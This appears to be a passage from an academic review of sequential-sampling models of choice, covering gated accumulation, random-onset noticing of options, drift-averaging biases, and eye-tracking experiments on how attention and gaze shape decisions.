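Steering the person's first look to the bad item makes them more than six times as likely to choose it, and the whole increase comes from choices they would otherwise have made for the good one. In Wei's equation, by contrast, making people notice an option with a negative drift makes them less likely to choose it.

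The theorem makes three assumptions about how the person allocates attention before anyone steers it. Where they look next depends on their current assessments of the items, not on how much time has passed. They don't spend time on items they have already rejected. When they look at something other than the target item, their assessment of the target doesn't affect which of the other items they look at, which is always true when there are only two items.

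A counterexample with three items shows that drawing attention to an item can make it less likely to be chosen. Each item is equally likely to be good or bad. The person looks at item 2 first and then at item 1 until they accept or reject it, so they choose item 1 half the time. If an advertiser makes them look at item 1 first, their own rule sends them to item 3 once their assessment of item 1 changes, and they examine item 3 until they accept or reject it. They return to item 1 only if they reject item 3, so the chance that they choose item 1 falls to at most a quarter.

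Gossner and colleagues defend the conditions by showing that at least one optimal way of allocating attention satisfies them when a person discounts the future, has independent beliefs about the items and faces fixed thresholds. The assumption of fixed thresholds matters because, in a model by Ke and Villas-Boas, the person demands more evidence before accepting one item if the other also looks good, and steering attention toward the target can sometimes reduce its chance of being chosen.

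### Choosing an unseen option by elimination

Many laboratory experiments require participants to pick one of the items. Gossner and colleagues model this by letting the person stop as soon as they have accepted an item or rejected all the others. With two items, a person who rejects the first therefore chooses the second, possibly without having looked at it.

Suppose both items are bad and the person looks at only one until they decide, with the same signals as before. They choose the item they looked at 15.5% of the time and the unseen one 84.5%. If both items are good, the percentages swap. So steering attention to an item now makes it more likely to be chosen if it is good and less likely if it is bad. Gossner and colleagues prove that this holds generally under the same conditions on attention, in the limit where the person demands almost perfect evidence before accepting or rejecting.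 They note that this matches earlier forced-choice experiments, which steered people's gaze towards desirable and unpleasant items.

The stopping rule causes the difference, not the outside option itself. Suppose people had to pick an item at random after rejecting everything, but could otherwise stop only by accepting one. Steering would then have exactly the same effect as when they could buy nothing.

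Choice by elimination also explains the 12% left over after switching off b's noise in Wei's model. With b's evidence stuck at zero, the lower threshold is the point at which the person rejects a. They can then take b unseen, but only if they know that there are exactly two options and that they must take one. The drift-diffusion model with b's drift and noise off therefore describes an option that a person knows about but has not examined. The closed threshold or the race is the right model for an option that they have not noticed.

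### Gated accumulators in visual search

Research on eye movements has produced a different kind of gate, which neuroscientists have compared with brain recordings. Schall (2013), in *Production, Control, and Visual Guidance of Saccadic Eye Movements*, reviews evidence from monkeys that a saccade, a rapid eye movement, begins when certain neurons reach a fixed firing rate. These movement neurons are in the frontal eye field, a part of the cortex that helps direct gaze, and in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure. Other neurons in the frontal eye field respond to what is visible and fire more strongly for objects that stand out or matter for the task.

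The gated accumulator model connects the two groups. It has an accumulator for each of eight places on a screen, which plays the part of the movement neurons, and the signals from the visual neurons feed the accumulators. A constant amount of inhibition, the gate, is subtracted from each signal first:

input to the accumulator = signal − gate, or zero if the signal is below the gate

A signal too weak to pass the gate contributes neither its average nor its fluctuations. The accumulators also leak, gradually losing what they have gathered, and each one inhibits the others. Leak and competition come from an earlier model in *The time course of perceptual choice* (2001), which matches a diffusion process in special cases. The accumulators have a little noise of their own that the gate does not block, but the model explains search performance even with this noise set to zero.

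The researchers trained two macaques to find a T or L among one, three or seven distractors and look at it. They built the model's input from the recorded activity of 59 visual neurons instead of assuming a drift. They then fitted eight parameters to the animals' choices and response times, using the same values for every number of distractors. The model reproduced the full spread of response times for correct and wrong choices, and the lower accuracy and slower responses when there were more distractors.

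The researchers then compared the accumulators with 22 movement neurons, without readjusting the parameters. For each extra object on the screen, activity in the neurons began to rise a median of 14.4 milliseconds later, and the model predicted 14.9. The neurons' starting level, rate of growth and final firing rate did not change reliably with the number of objects, and the model reproduced this. It was less accurate on some details. With four objects, it predicted faster responses on trials with a higher starting level, but the neurons showed no such link.

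The comparison with simpler versions is the strongest evidence for the gate, although the animals' behaviour alone did not settle the question.

- A gated race without competition got the order of the response times on error trials wrong. A measure that penalises extra parameters did not separate it clearly from the full model.
- A gated model closer to drift-diffusion, where each signal is reduced by the signals for other places, got both error times and accuracy wrong.
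- A model with competition but no gate and no leak failed because the background activity of the visual neurons set off eye movements too early.
- A model with competition and leak but no gate matched the behaviour about as well as the full model. However, it predicted a strong link between starting activity and response time that the movement neurons did not show.

Response times and choices could therefore not tell a gate from a leak, and it took recordings from neurons to favour the gate.

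This gate behaves as Wei's claim requires, since an object whose signal never exceeds it is chosen only through the small noise inside the accumulators, if at all. But the gate depends on the signal's current strength, so it can close again when the signal weakens, whereas a person who has noticed a television does not usually forget it. The animals also knew that there was a target and were looking for it. The experiments support the idea that the brain can hold evidence back before accumulating it, but they did not test choices among goods that the subject had missed altogether.

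In newer work, a gate sets when accumulation starts. Caie et al. (2025), in *Choice anticipation as gated accumulation of sensory predictions*, studied people who were free to choose where to move their eyes. Their model replaces the usual fixed delay before accumulation with a trigger that combines a constantly fluctuating baseline and delayed visual information. The same model captured the reaction time distributions for several delays at once.

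## Noticing an option at a random moment

Averaged gating and random-onset gating can lead to different choices even when the average evidence is the same, because each person decides from their own evidence, not the group's average.

Wei writes that decision-makers cannot start accumulating evidence for an option until it is in their consideration set, which is random-onset gating, but Wei's equation uses averaged gating.

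### Half the drift for everyone, or the full drift for half

Suppose v(a) = 1, v(b) = 3 and λ = σ = 1, so b is much the better option. Everyone notices a. Half the people also notice b at the start, and the other half never do. The noticing weight of b is therefore 0.5 throughout, and under averaged gating everyone has a net drift of

1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5

The formula for two thresholds then gives a 38% chance of choosing a.

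If each person has their own drift, people who noticed b have a net drift of 1 − 3 = −2 and choose a 12% of the time. People who did not notice b have a drift of 1. If b still adds noise for them, they choose a 73% of the time, and 43% of the whole group chooses a. Under strict gating, people who never notice b can only choose a, which raises the share of the group choosing a to 56%.

| Version | Chance of choosing a, b unnoticed | Chance of choosing a, b noticed | Whole group |
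|---|---|---|---|
| averaged gating | same drift for everyone | same drift for everyone | 38% |
| b's drift on or off, noise always on | 73% | 12% | 43% |
| b's drift and noise on or off | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| strict gating | 100% | 12% | 56% |
| no noise in the choice | 100% | 0% | 50% |

So the answer to which option most people choose depends on the version. Under averaged gating it is b, and under strict gating it is a. (The 50% in the third row is an accident of these numbers. In the last row it is simply the half of the group that never saw b.)

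The gap between 38% and 43% arises because the chance of choosing a is an S-shaped function of the drift. If the function were a straight line, the average of the choices at drifts of 1 and −2 would equal the choice at the average drift of −0.5. The curve is nearly straight in the middle, so the gap is small here, but it grows as b gets better. With v(b) = 10, averaged gating gives everyone a net drift of −4, and 2% choose a. If b's evidence is instead fully on or fully off for each person, 37% choose a, and under strict gating 50% do. The figure is so low under averaged gating because the model counts half of b's evidence even for people who have never noticed b, and nearly all of them choose b.

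Averaged gating gives the correct average net evidence as long as nobody has stopped. At time 1, ignoring the thresholds, the average is −0.5 whether everyone has a drift of −0.5 or half have a drift of 1 and half have −2. But the standard deviation is 1.4 in the first case and 2.1 in the second, where drift varies between people. The average decision time is 0.49 for everyone under averaged gating, but under strict gating it is 0.38 for people who noticed b and 1.00 for people who did not.

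Averaged gating would be correct for each person if their awareness of b switched on and off many times before they decided. If it was on half the time, their evidence would grow at close to half speed. Attention does switch back and forth in some models, such as Diederich and Oswald's (2014) *Sequential sampling model for multiattribute choice alternatives with random attention time*, where it moves between the features of the options and stays on each for a random time. But that is attention to things the person already knows about. Someone who finds a second television on page three of a search doesn't repeatedly forget and rediscover it before deciding.

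### Deciding before the better option comes into view

In the example, people either noticed b at once or never did. If they instead notice it at a constant rate k, the probability that they still haven't noticed b at time t is exp(−kt). Until they notice b, only evidence about a accumulates, and only a's threshold can end the decision. If they reach that threshold before noticing b, they choose a without considering b.

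If a person would reach a's threshold at time T, the chance that they have not noticed b by then is exp(−kT). For the whole group, the chance is the average of exp(−kT) over the distribution of T. *Levy Processes* uses the same averaging step for a Brownian motion that runs against an independent random clock.

The average follows from the kind of argument that gave the choice formula for two thresholds. Write V(t) for the evidence about a, with drift v(a) and noise σ, and look for a number θ such that

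exp(θV(t) − kt)

keeps an average of exactly 1. The drift and the noise together make exp(θV(t)) grow at the rate θv(a) + θ²σ²/2, so this rate must equal k. The positive solution is

θ = (√(v(a)² + 2kσ²) − v(a)) / σ²

At the moment the person stops, V equals λ, so the quantity is exp(θλ) × exp(−kT). Its average is still 1, and therefore the average of exp(−kT) is exp(−θλ):

chance of deciding before noticing b = exp(−λ(√(v(a)² + 2kσ²) − v(a)) / σ²)

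For σ = 1, *The alternating marked point process of h-slopes of the drifted Brownian motion* (2007) gives the same expression. The version for any σ is the limit of a formula in *Three essays on stopping* (2019) for a process with a reflecting barrier, as the distance to the barrier grows. *An Introduction to Applied Probability and Stochastic Processes* (2026) covers the case with no drift.

With v(a) = k = σ = 1, the chance of reaching λ before noticing b is 48% at λ = 1 and 11% at λ = 3. Reaching 3 requires climbing one unit three times without noticing b, so the chance is 0.48 cubed, or 0.11. The table changes one quantity at a time from the case where v(a), k, σ and λ all equal 1.

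| Setting | Chance of deciding before noticing b |
|---|---|
| λ = v(a) = k = σ = 1 | 48% |
| higher threshold, λ = 3 | 11% |
| faster noticing, k = 2 | 29% |
| better first option, v(a) = 2 | 64% |
| more noise, σ = 2 | 61% |
| no drift, v(a) = 0 | 24% |

A better first option makes the person more likely to decide without ever noticing the second one, however good the second one is. More noise has the same effect, although the mean decision time stays at λ/v(a) = 1. Without noise, everyone would decide at exactly time 1, and 37% would not yet have noticed b. Noise makes some people decide earlier and others later, and deciding earlier raises the chance of missing b by more than deciding later lowers it. Someone who decides at time 0.2 has an 82% chance of having missed b, and someone who decides at 1.8 has a 17% chance. The average is 49%, compared with 37% without noise.

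In a model of individual people, the spread of noticing times also affects how many decide before noticing b. The share is 48% if people notice b at random moments that average 1, and 67% if everyone notices it at exactly time 1. It is lower in the random case because a constant rate of noticing means that many people notice b very soon. Averaged gating gives the same final loss of evidence for b in both cases.

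People who notice b in time can still choose a, because a has a head start. Suppose v(b) = 3 again. Once the person notices b, the net evidence drifts at −2 with the noise of both options, and b can be chosen if the evidence reaches its threshold.

| Threshold | Decide before noticing b | Choose a in total | Choose a if everyone notices b at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 48% | 59% | 12% |
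| λ = 3 | 11% | 15% | 0.2% |

At λ = 1, about a fifth of the people who notice b in time choose a anyway. Raising the threshold helps because it gives people longer to notice b and gives the evidence for b longer to make up for its late start.

### Averaging over people and averaging over time

Averaged gating replaces drifts that differ between people with their average. Researchers who study gaze often average over time instead. Fitting an attentional drift-diffusion model exactly, with a drift that changes at every shift of gaze, can take days or weeks of computing. Many studies have therefore replaced each trial's changing drift with its average up to the moment of decision, then used the formulas for a constant drift.

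Liu, Fengler and colleagues (2025) prove in *Time-Averaged Drift Approximations are Inconsistent for Inference in Drift Diffusion Models* that averaging the drift over time can make an estimator inconsistent, meaning its estimates can stay wrong however large the sample.

The proof uses a model with one threshold, at 1, and noise of 1. The drift is μ for the first half unit of time and zero afterwards. The researcher knows when the drift stops and wants to estimate μ from the decision times alone. The shortcut replaces the changing drift with its average up to the decision. If someone decides at time 2, the drift acted for a quarter of that time, so the shortcut assigns the trial a constant drift of μ/4.

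The estimate is a weighted average of one value per trial, the drift that would have carried the evidence to the threshold without noise. For a trial that ends before time 0.5, this is 1 divided by the decision time, which is more than 2. For a trial that ends later, it is 1/0.5 = 2, since the drift acted for only half a unit of time. No trial contributes less than 2, so the estimate always exceeds 2, even if the true drift is zero and noise alone carries the evidence to the threshold. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate also exceeds the true μ, whatever μ is. With a constant drift the same procedure is sound, because slow trials then contribute small values that pull the estimate down.

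In a simulation of 10,000 trials with a true drift of 1, the shortcut gave a drift estimate of 2.6. The correct likelihood, the probability of the data under the model that generated them, gave an estimate of 0.996.

Liu and colleagues have no proof for the case with two thresholds, but their simulations show the same kind of error. They let the drift alternate between 1 and −0.8 as a simulated gaze moved back and forth, with about four looks per trial. From 10,000 trials, the shortcut gave drift estimates of 1.68 and −1.48, while the correct likelihood gave 1.003 and −0.796.

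The shortcut's error varies in size, so it can distort comparisons between groups. Liu and colleagues simulated two populations that discounted the option out of view by factors of 0.30 and 0.35, where a lower factor means that gaze matters more. The populations also differed in how widely their ratings of the items varied. In 200 simulations, they tested at the 5% significance level whether the first population had the higher factor, although it actually had the lower one. The shortcut produced a false positive in 69 of the 200 tests, and the correct likelihood in none. In a second set-up, the first population did have the higher factor but a much lower threshold. The correct likelihood detected the difference in factors 72 times out of 200, and the shortcut twice.

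None of this refutes Wei's equation. The time average fails because the drift assigned to a trial depends on when the trial ended, so the decision time must be known before the model can generate it. The resulting "probabilities" do not add up to 1. Wei's equation averages over people at a given moment. Its drift depends on elapsed time, not on when anybody decides, so it is a proper probability model, and the drifts could be recovered in the usual way from data it generated.

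Averaged gating can underestimate an option's value when the data come from people who notice options individually. In the earlier group, half notice b at the start and the rest never do, with v(a) = λ = σ = 1. An analyst who knows this but assumes averaged gating estimates v(b) from the share of people who choose a. If the group follows strict gating and the true v(b) is 3, 56% choose a and the analyst estimates v(b) as 1.5. Since at least half the group must choose a, the estimate can never exceed 2, however good b is and however many people take part.

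A researcher who recorded when each person first saw b might still use a time average, multiplying v(b) by the share of the decision time during which b was in view. Liu and colleagues examined this shortcut and warn against it for any drift that changes over time, so the model has to include the time at which each person first saw b.

### Attributes that start late

Experimenters have already tested models with an onset, but mostly for attributes rather than options. An attribute is a feature on which the options differ, such as the size of a payment or the wait before it arrives.

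The standard drift-diffusion model already has a kind of random onset. *Vision for the blind* describes drift and noise as jumping together from zero to their full values at a random time, on average 300 to 600 milliseconds after the stimulus appears. Both options share this onset, so it delays the decision without favouring either. Starting-time models instead give each attribute its own start time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Drift Diffusion Model* lists these attribute latencies among the extensions of the basic model.

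For a choice between two delayed payments, the drift at time t is

(weight of amount × difference in amount) + (weight of delay × difference in delay, once t exceeds the lag)

if amount comes first, and the other way round if delay does. Put v(a) in place of the amount term and −v(b) in place of the delay term, and this is the random-onset model for options, except that the lag is one fixed number per person. There are two further differences. The noise runs at full strength from the start, and both thresholds are open throughout. Applied to options, a starting-time model would therefore behave like the version in which 43% choose a, and would let people choose an option they had not noticed.

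*Attribute latencies causally shape intertemporal decisions* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports the most thorough experiments, which were run with students at Zhejiang University. In the first, 126 participants made 300 choices between a smaller payment sooner and a larger one later, for example 40 yuan in 7 days or 60 yuan in 30 days. The researchers paid out one randomly selected choice.

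They measured the lag between the attributes in two ways. First, they used only the path of the computer mouse, testing at 101 moments in each trial whether the cursor's direction depended on the difference in amount and on the difference in delay. They took an attribute's onset to be the earliest moment from which it reliably influenced the direction until the end of the trial. Second, they fitted a starting-time model to the choices and response times. In that model, amount entered 0.33 seconds before delay on average, and people took about 2.1 seconds to respond. The two methods agreed on which attribute came first for 117 of the 126 people.

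Participants' lags in one half of the trials correlated at 0.90 with their patience in the other half, measured as the share of larger, later payments they chose. This correlation doesn't establish which causes which. Someone may look at the amounts first because they care mostly about money. *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* cites several studies in which people begin to process important attributes earlier. If the same is true of options, people will tend to notice them earlier when they already expect to like them.

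Chen and colleagues therefore varied the lag in four further experiments. They showed one attribute of both payments first and the second attribute either 3 or 1.5 seconds later. The table gives the share of choices for the larger, later payment.

| Experiment | Second attribute appears after | Amount first | Both at once | Delay first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 (49 people) | 3 seconds | 63% | 58% | 53% |
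| Study 3 (43 people) | 1.5 seconds, no choice before then | 57% | 53% | 48% |
| Study 4 (69 people) | 3 seconds | 67% | 59% | 55% |
| Study 5 (66 people) | 1.5 seconds, no choice before then | 64% | 59% | 55% |

Showing the amount first made people more patient in every experiment, and showing the delay first made them less patient. Mouse paths in Studies 4 and 5 confirmed that display order shifted the lag in the expected direction.

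Studies 3 and 5 are more informative for a model of noticing because participants could not choose until they had seen everything, and the display order still shifted choices by 9 percentage points. An attribute that appears late has less influence even if it appears before the decision, just as an option that people notice late never recovers the evidence it lost.

In Study 4, participants could choose before the second attribute appeared. They did so in 45% of trials when the amount came first and in 17% when the delay came first. These early choices are the closest these experiments come to a decision made before the person notices option b. The resemblance is limited because participants knew the missing information was about to appear, whereas a shopper who has not noticed a second television does not know there is anything to wait for.

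The evidence for the manipulation is stronger than the evidence for the model. On new data, the starting-time model predicted choices and response times slightly, but not significantly, better than a standard drift-diffusion model. Chen and colleagues think this is because an early attribute and a starting point biased towards one option have similar effects, mainly on fast decisions. The two effects can be told apart only by comparing trials, because the starting bias stays the same whatever the options are, while the effect of an early attribute depends on its value in that trial. Anyone trying to detect late noticing of options from choices and response times would face the same difficulty.

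An attribute that starts late also differs from an option that starts late. When the delays are missing, people still know the size of both payments and can choose either. Hiding an option removes all evidence about it and, under strict gating, makes it impossible to choose. None of the four experiments hid an option, so they support the claim that evidence starts to count at different moments but leave open whether an option's threshold can stay closed, preventing people from choosing it.

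A difference in when people start weighing a piece of information can also look like a difference in preference. In *Relative social status alters the synchrony of attribute integration in altruistic decisions*, Ni and Li (2025) had people guess which of two displays contained more dots, then told them how they had done compared with another player. The task was so hard that people performed at chance, and the researchers fixed the feedback in advance to make them feel superior, equal or inferior to the other player. Participants then chose between two ways of dividing money between themselves and that player.

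People who had just done worse chose more generously. In an ordinary regression of choices on payoffs, they appeared to give less weight to their own payoff and more to the other player's. Ni and Li then compared four drift-diffusion models, in which status changed the weights of the two payoffs, their relative start times, both, or the weights with a fixed lag between start times. The model in which status changed only the start times fitted best. In that model, lower status brought the other player's payoff into the decision earlier relative to the person's own. The result held in the original sample of 65 people and in two further samples of 105 and 68.

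On this account, low status changes what people think of first rather than making them care more about others. Fitting a model with one common start time would make this look like a change in taste. The inference is less direct than in the payment experiments because Ni and Li manipulated status, not the order in which the payoffs came up. They also estimated the start times from the same choices and response times that the model had to explain, without mouse paths or a staggered display as a check.

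The third set of results bears on Wei's idea that salience drives noticing. In *Older adults process the probability of winning sooner but weigh it less*, Chen, Lombardi and colleagues (2022) fitted starting-time models to the choices of 44 younger and 51 older adults. In each trial, participants accepted or rejected a lottery in which they could win or lose the same number of points. Both age groups considered the probability of winning before the size of the stake. Probability's head start was 0.36 seconds longer among the older adults (95% interval 0.10 to 0.65), but they gave it less weight relative to the stake than the younger adults did. The longer head start may mean that older people turned to the more useful information first, or only that they took longer to consider the stake.

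In some trials a coloured square showed the chances of winning and losing as green and red areas. This made the probability more salient and increased the weight people gave it, but did not bring it into the decision any earlier. The estimated change in its head start over the stake was −0.02 seconds, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.26. In Wei's salience model, by contrast, a more striking option enters the consideration set sooner and its drift stays the same. The experiment is not a fair test of that model, because the text already displayed the probability in every trial and there was only one lottery to consider. Still, an experimenter who makes an option more conspicuous cannot assume that this changes only when people notice it.

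## What eye-tracking experiments show about unseen options

Eye trackers record which options a person looks at and for how long, so they come closer than choices alone to showing what the person has noticed. Researchers have used them to test whether people choose only options they have looked at, and how looking at an option affects the choice. In Wei's verbal description, evidence for an option counts only after the person has noticed it, and then counts in full. Most models of gaze instead give an option's evidence more weight while the person looks at it and less when they look away.

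### A dial for two snacks

The standard dial is the attentional drift-diffusion model, which Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010) introduced in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*. The drift of the net evidence is

v(a) − θv(b) while the person looks at a

θv(a) − v(b) while the person looks at b

The discount factor θ lies between 0 and 1. With θ = 1, gaze makes no difference and the model is the standard one. With θ = 0, the person gathers evidence only about the option in front of their eyes. (The paper prints the second line with its signs reversed, which would make looking at b help a.)

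The experimenters asked 39 Caltech students, who had not eaten for three hours, to rate 70 snacks and then make 100 choices between two snacks they did not dislike. Each student ate the snack they had picked in one randomly drawn trial. Fitting the model to the choices and response times in half of the trials gave θ = 0.3, so a snack counted for 30% of its value while the student was looking at the other one. Tests rejected both θ = 1 and θ = 0. Separate fits for each student gave estimates of θ that averaged 0.52 and varied widely, though 35 of the 39 were below 1. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* could not reliably recover θ in simulations, although it recovered the model's other parameters, so the individual estimates deserve some caution.

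The version with θ = 0 does not match the students' choices. All the snacks had positive or neutral ratings, so evidence about one snack alone never counts against it. The net evidence would therefore move towards whichever snack the student was looking at, and students would end up choosing the last snack they looked at even when it was much worse than the other. In fact, they usually rejected the last snack if it was much worse.

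The table compares the dial with noticing when v(a) = 1, v(b) = 2 and θ = 0.3, and the person looks at a, then b, then a again. It gives the drift of the net evidence during each look, with positive values favouring a.

| Looking at | Attentional model | Random-onset gating |
|---|---|---|
| a, before having seen b | 0.4 | 1 |
| b | −1.7 | −1 |
| a again | 0.4 | −1 |

If each look lasts half a unit of time, the average net evidence ends at −0.45 in the attentional model and −0.5 under random-onset gating. These averages would be hard to tell apart, but the paths to them differ. In the attentional model, each look back at a undoes some of the progress towards b. Under gating, gaze has no effect once the person has noticed both options.

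The other difference is that an option the person never looks at still counts in part in the attentional model. If the person looks only at a, the drift is 0.4, and with λ = σ = 1 they choose b 40% of the time, compared with 27% under Wei's equation. If v(b) were 4, the drift would be −0.2, and the person would choose b more than half the time without ever looking at it. Setting θ = 0 gives Wei's equation for an option that nobody notices, including the 27% chance of choosing it.

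The attentional model describes a choice between two options the person already knows are there. Taken literally, it is a poor model of choices that include an option the person has never seen, such as a television on a page they did not open.

### More attributes and a third option

Fisher (2021), in *A multiattribute attentional drift diffusion model*, separately estimated the effects of looking away from an option and looking away from one of its attributes. Thirty-four people chose between two bundles, each containing a food they liked and a food they disliked, knowing that they would have to eat some of both. On average, 60% of the value of the unattended bundle counted, and 80% of the value of the unattended attribute. Both reductions are smaller than the one in the original experiment.

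In *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour*, Molter, Thomas and colleagues (2022) had 40 people choose among three gambles. A model that discounted the gambles a person was not looking at explained the choices best overall, ahead of several traditional models of risky choice and an established model that did not use gaze.

Some trials included a decoy, a gamble slightly worse than one of the other two in both prize and chance of winning. People chose the decoy only about 2% of the time, but they chose the gamble it resembled 12 percentage points more often than the remaining one. The decoy resembled each of the two main gambles equally often, so a general preference for one of them cannot explain the gap. Manzini and Mariotti's model of noticing can explain very little of it. In that model, a new option takes choices from an existing one only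 by being chosen itself, so a decoy with 2% of the choices could take at most two percentage points from either gamble. The gaze model did better, and people looked slightly longer at the gamble the decoy resembled. But the model underestimated the effect in the people who showed it most strongly, and fitting their choices required another mechanism, in which similar options inhibit each other.

### More snacks than anyone looks at

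People can easily look at every option when a screen shows only two or three. Experiments with larger displays are closer to the shopper's problem.

Wei cites the eye-tracking experiment in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues, 2011). In it, 41 hungry students had three seconds to choose one of 4, 9 or 16 snacks and faced a $3 penalty if they were late.

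| Snacks on screen | Snacks looked at | Share looked at | Chose the best they had looked at | Same, if choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3 | 83% | 76% | 30% |
| 9 | 4.9 | 54% | 73% | 20% |
| 16 | 5.5 | 35% | 69% | 18% |

Adding options mainly makes people more likely to overlook the best one, though they also choose somewhat worse among the options they see. With 4 snacks, students failed to see the best one during their initial search in 32% of trials, and failed to choose the best of those they had seen in 24%. With 16 snacks, these figures rose to 57% and 31%.

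Reutskaja and colleagues compared three rules for ending the search. Under the first, people look at as many snacks as time allows. Under the second, they stop at the first snack that is good enough. Under the third, a hybrid that fitted best, the chance of stopping rises gradually with the time spent and with the value of the best snack seen so far. Even a very attractive snack ended the search no more than about half the time. The hybrid rule agrees with the random-onset calculation, in which a better first option makes the person more likely to decide before noticing the second.

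The experiment cannot show how often people choose something they have not looked at. Students chose a snack by pressing a key while looking at it, so they had looked at every snack they chose.

Thomas, Molter and Krajbich (2021), in *Uncovering the computational mechanisms underlying many-alternative choice*, removed the time limit and showed 49 people 9, 16, 25 or 36 snacks. The share of snacks people looked at fell by 1.52 percentage points for each extra item, or about 41 points from 9 snacks to 36. People chose the best of the snacks they had looked at 84% of the time, regardless of display size.

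Here people could choose a snack they had not looked at. They pressed the space bar once they had decided and then had three seconds to click on their choice. The researchers discarded any trial in which the person clicked on a snack they had not looked at before pressing the bar. They did not report the number of these trials, but all exclusions, including late clicks and clicks on empty space, came to about 4 trials in 50. So people chose an unseen snack in at most about 8% of trials. In some of those trials, the person may have first looked at the snack between pressing the bar and clicking, when the eye tracker was off.

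### A gate with or without a dial

Thomas and colleagues then compared three kinds of model. In all three, a snack that the person has not looked at receives no evidence.

- Probabilistic satisficing is close to the hybrid rule. The chance of stopping rises with time and with the best value seen, and the person then chooses among the snacks they have seen, with better ones more likely.
- Independent accumulation is a race in which each snack's accumulator starts when the person first looks at it. This is almost exactly the race with random onsets that would make Wei's claim true.
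- Relative accumulation is a race in which a snack's drift depends on how its value compares with the best of the other snacks seen.

Each model came in a passive and an active version. In the passive version, looking only decides which snacks are in the running. The active version adds a dial, and the value of a snack becomes

g × (value + bonus) + (1 − g) × θ × value

where g is the share of the time that the person spends looking at it. The bonus is a fixed amount for being in view, and θ is the discount factor as before.

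| Snacks on screen | People best fitted by an active model | People best fitted by active satisficing |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 82% | 39% |
| 16 | 94% | 65% |
| 25 | 90% | 47% |
| 36 | 86% | 51% |

A pure gate therefore fitted best for fewer than one person in five at every set size. This is good evidence that a gate alone is not enough, but it doesn't test whether people must look at a snack before they can choose it. None of the models allowed choices of unseen snacks, and the researchers had already removed the trials in which people made them.

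The satisficing model did slightly better on choices and response times, but the relative accumulation model was clearly better at reproducing how strongly each person's choices followed their gaze. The independent accumulation model, the closest to random-onset gating, did worst overall, even with an adjustable parameter. Its predicted response times were too short for fast people and too long for slow people, and it captured little of the difference between people who usually found the best snack and those who did not. One reason may be that it doesn't compare options, so evidence for a mediocre snack accumulates just as fast beside a good snack as beside a bad one.

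The estimated discount factor also depended heavily on the model. It averaged between 0.53 and 0.72 in the satisficing and relative models but about 0.01 in the independent one. Both accumulator models replace the sequence of looks with shares of time, a simplification that Liu and colleagues showed can bias estimates. The figure of about 0.3 therefore comes from one model and one set of snack choices, and can't be assumed to hold in other settings.

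Thomas and colleagues raise a further problem with their design. They used only 80 snacks, and each appeared about 50 times, so participants could have learned what was on offer and searched for a favourite. Someone searching for a chocolate bar they expect to find has already noticed it, in the sense that matters to Wei, before looking at it.

### Does looking change the choice or follow it?

People look longer at the options they choose. This may be because looking at an option raises its value to them, which Pleskac (2023) calls "attention-induced valuation", or because they look longer at options they already like or are about to choose.

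Krajbich and colleagues had some evidence for the first view. People's first look was no more likely to fall on the better snack, and how long they looked at a snack did not depend on how much they liked it. Gaze seemed to influence choices without depending on value. The researchers also simulated a model in which a growing preference lengthened people's looks and gaze had no effect on the choice. It could match the link between looking time and choice only by producing far too many looks. However, they said their data could not establish causation.

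Results from larger displays weaken this argument. In the experiment with 9 to 36 snacks, people were 2 percentage points more likely to look at a snack for each extra point on a seven-point liking scale, and they looked at better-liked snacks for longer. *Visual fixation patterns during economic choice reflect covert valuation processes* reports that monkeys' judgements of value also steered their eyes, and that these judgements were separable from the ones that guided their choices. When a monkey looked at only one of the options in a trial, it was still more likely to choose that option after the researchers controlled for the difference in value, so value may influence looking while looking also influences choice.

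Experimenters have tested whether gaze affects choice by showing one option for longer than another or using cues to direct the eyes. People tend to choose the option that received more attention. In Fisher's second study, steering people's gaze to particular foods in the bundles changed their choices in the way the model predicted.

The most recent experiments, in *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects* (Le Pelley and Newell, 2026), controlled when people chose. Participants saw a guaranteed number of points on one side of the screen and a 50% chance of a larger number on the other. The computer asked for a choice once they had looked at a target option for at least 0.75 seconds and at the other for at least 0.25 seconds. It adjusted the amounts from trial to trial until the person was indifferent between the two options. People valued 100 guaranteed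 points the same as a 50% chance of 266 when the risky option was the target, and the same as a 50% chance of 283 when the safe option was the target.

This shift is small, and it came from the last look. In the first experiment, the prompt usually arrived while people were looking at the target, but they had looked at the other option for longer in total (0.92 seconds against 0.75). Le Pelley and Newell conclude that the cause cannot be mere exposure, in which people come to like what is familiar, but could be faster accumulation of evidence for the option in view.

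However, the prompt set when people chose without changing where they looked. If a person's preference wavers and their eyes follow it, a prompt that arrives while they are looking at the risky option will tend to come when they favour it, which would produce the same shift. The experiment does establish that the timing of the prompt affects people's answers. Because people had normally looked at both options before the prompt, the experiment is relevant to whether gaze changes the weight given to evidence, but it doesn't test whether an option must be noticed before its evidence counts.

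### Looking at what one has already chosen

The strongest challenge to the attentional model comes from Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), one of whom helped invent it. In *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, they tested two of the model's predictions on data from earlier food-choice experiments.

The first follows from the equations. When the eyes move from b to a, the drift changes by

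(1 − θ) × (v(a) + v(b))

which is 2.1 in the example above and would be 4.2 if both snacks were twice as good. The last look should therefore predict the choice better when both snacks are attractive. In four datasets, the link either did not change with the snacks' total value or became weaker.

The second prediction is that the chosen snack's lead in looking time will be larger when people choose a snack they rated lower than when they choose the higher-rated one. If looking pushes people towards an option, most choices of a lower-rated snack should come after the person has looked at it for an unusually long time. Zylberberg and colleagues found no significant difference in data from six studies.

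The researchers then built a model in which gaze does not influence the decision. The person accumulates evidence in the standard way until it reaches a threshold. The eyes then move to the chosen snack, after about 0.35 seconds on average, and the hand usually presses the key a little later, so the last look tends to fall on the chosen snack. Although the researchers fitted this model only to choices and response times, it reproduced the tendency to choose the last snack looked at and the gradual shift of gaze towards the chosen snack before the response. It also correctly predicted that this shift would continue after the key press.

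The model underestimates how strongly total looking time predicts choices. It also fails to predict that, when people made only two or three looks, a longer first look made them more likely to choose the first snack. Adding the late eye movement to the attentional model also fails, because the combined version still predicts too large a gap in looking time for choices that contradicted the ratings. Zylberberg and colleagues conclude that gaze before a response probably reflects both the decision and its aftermath.

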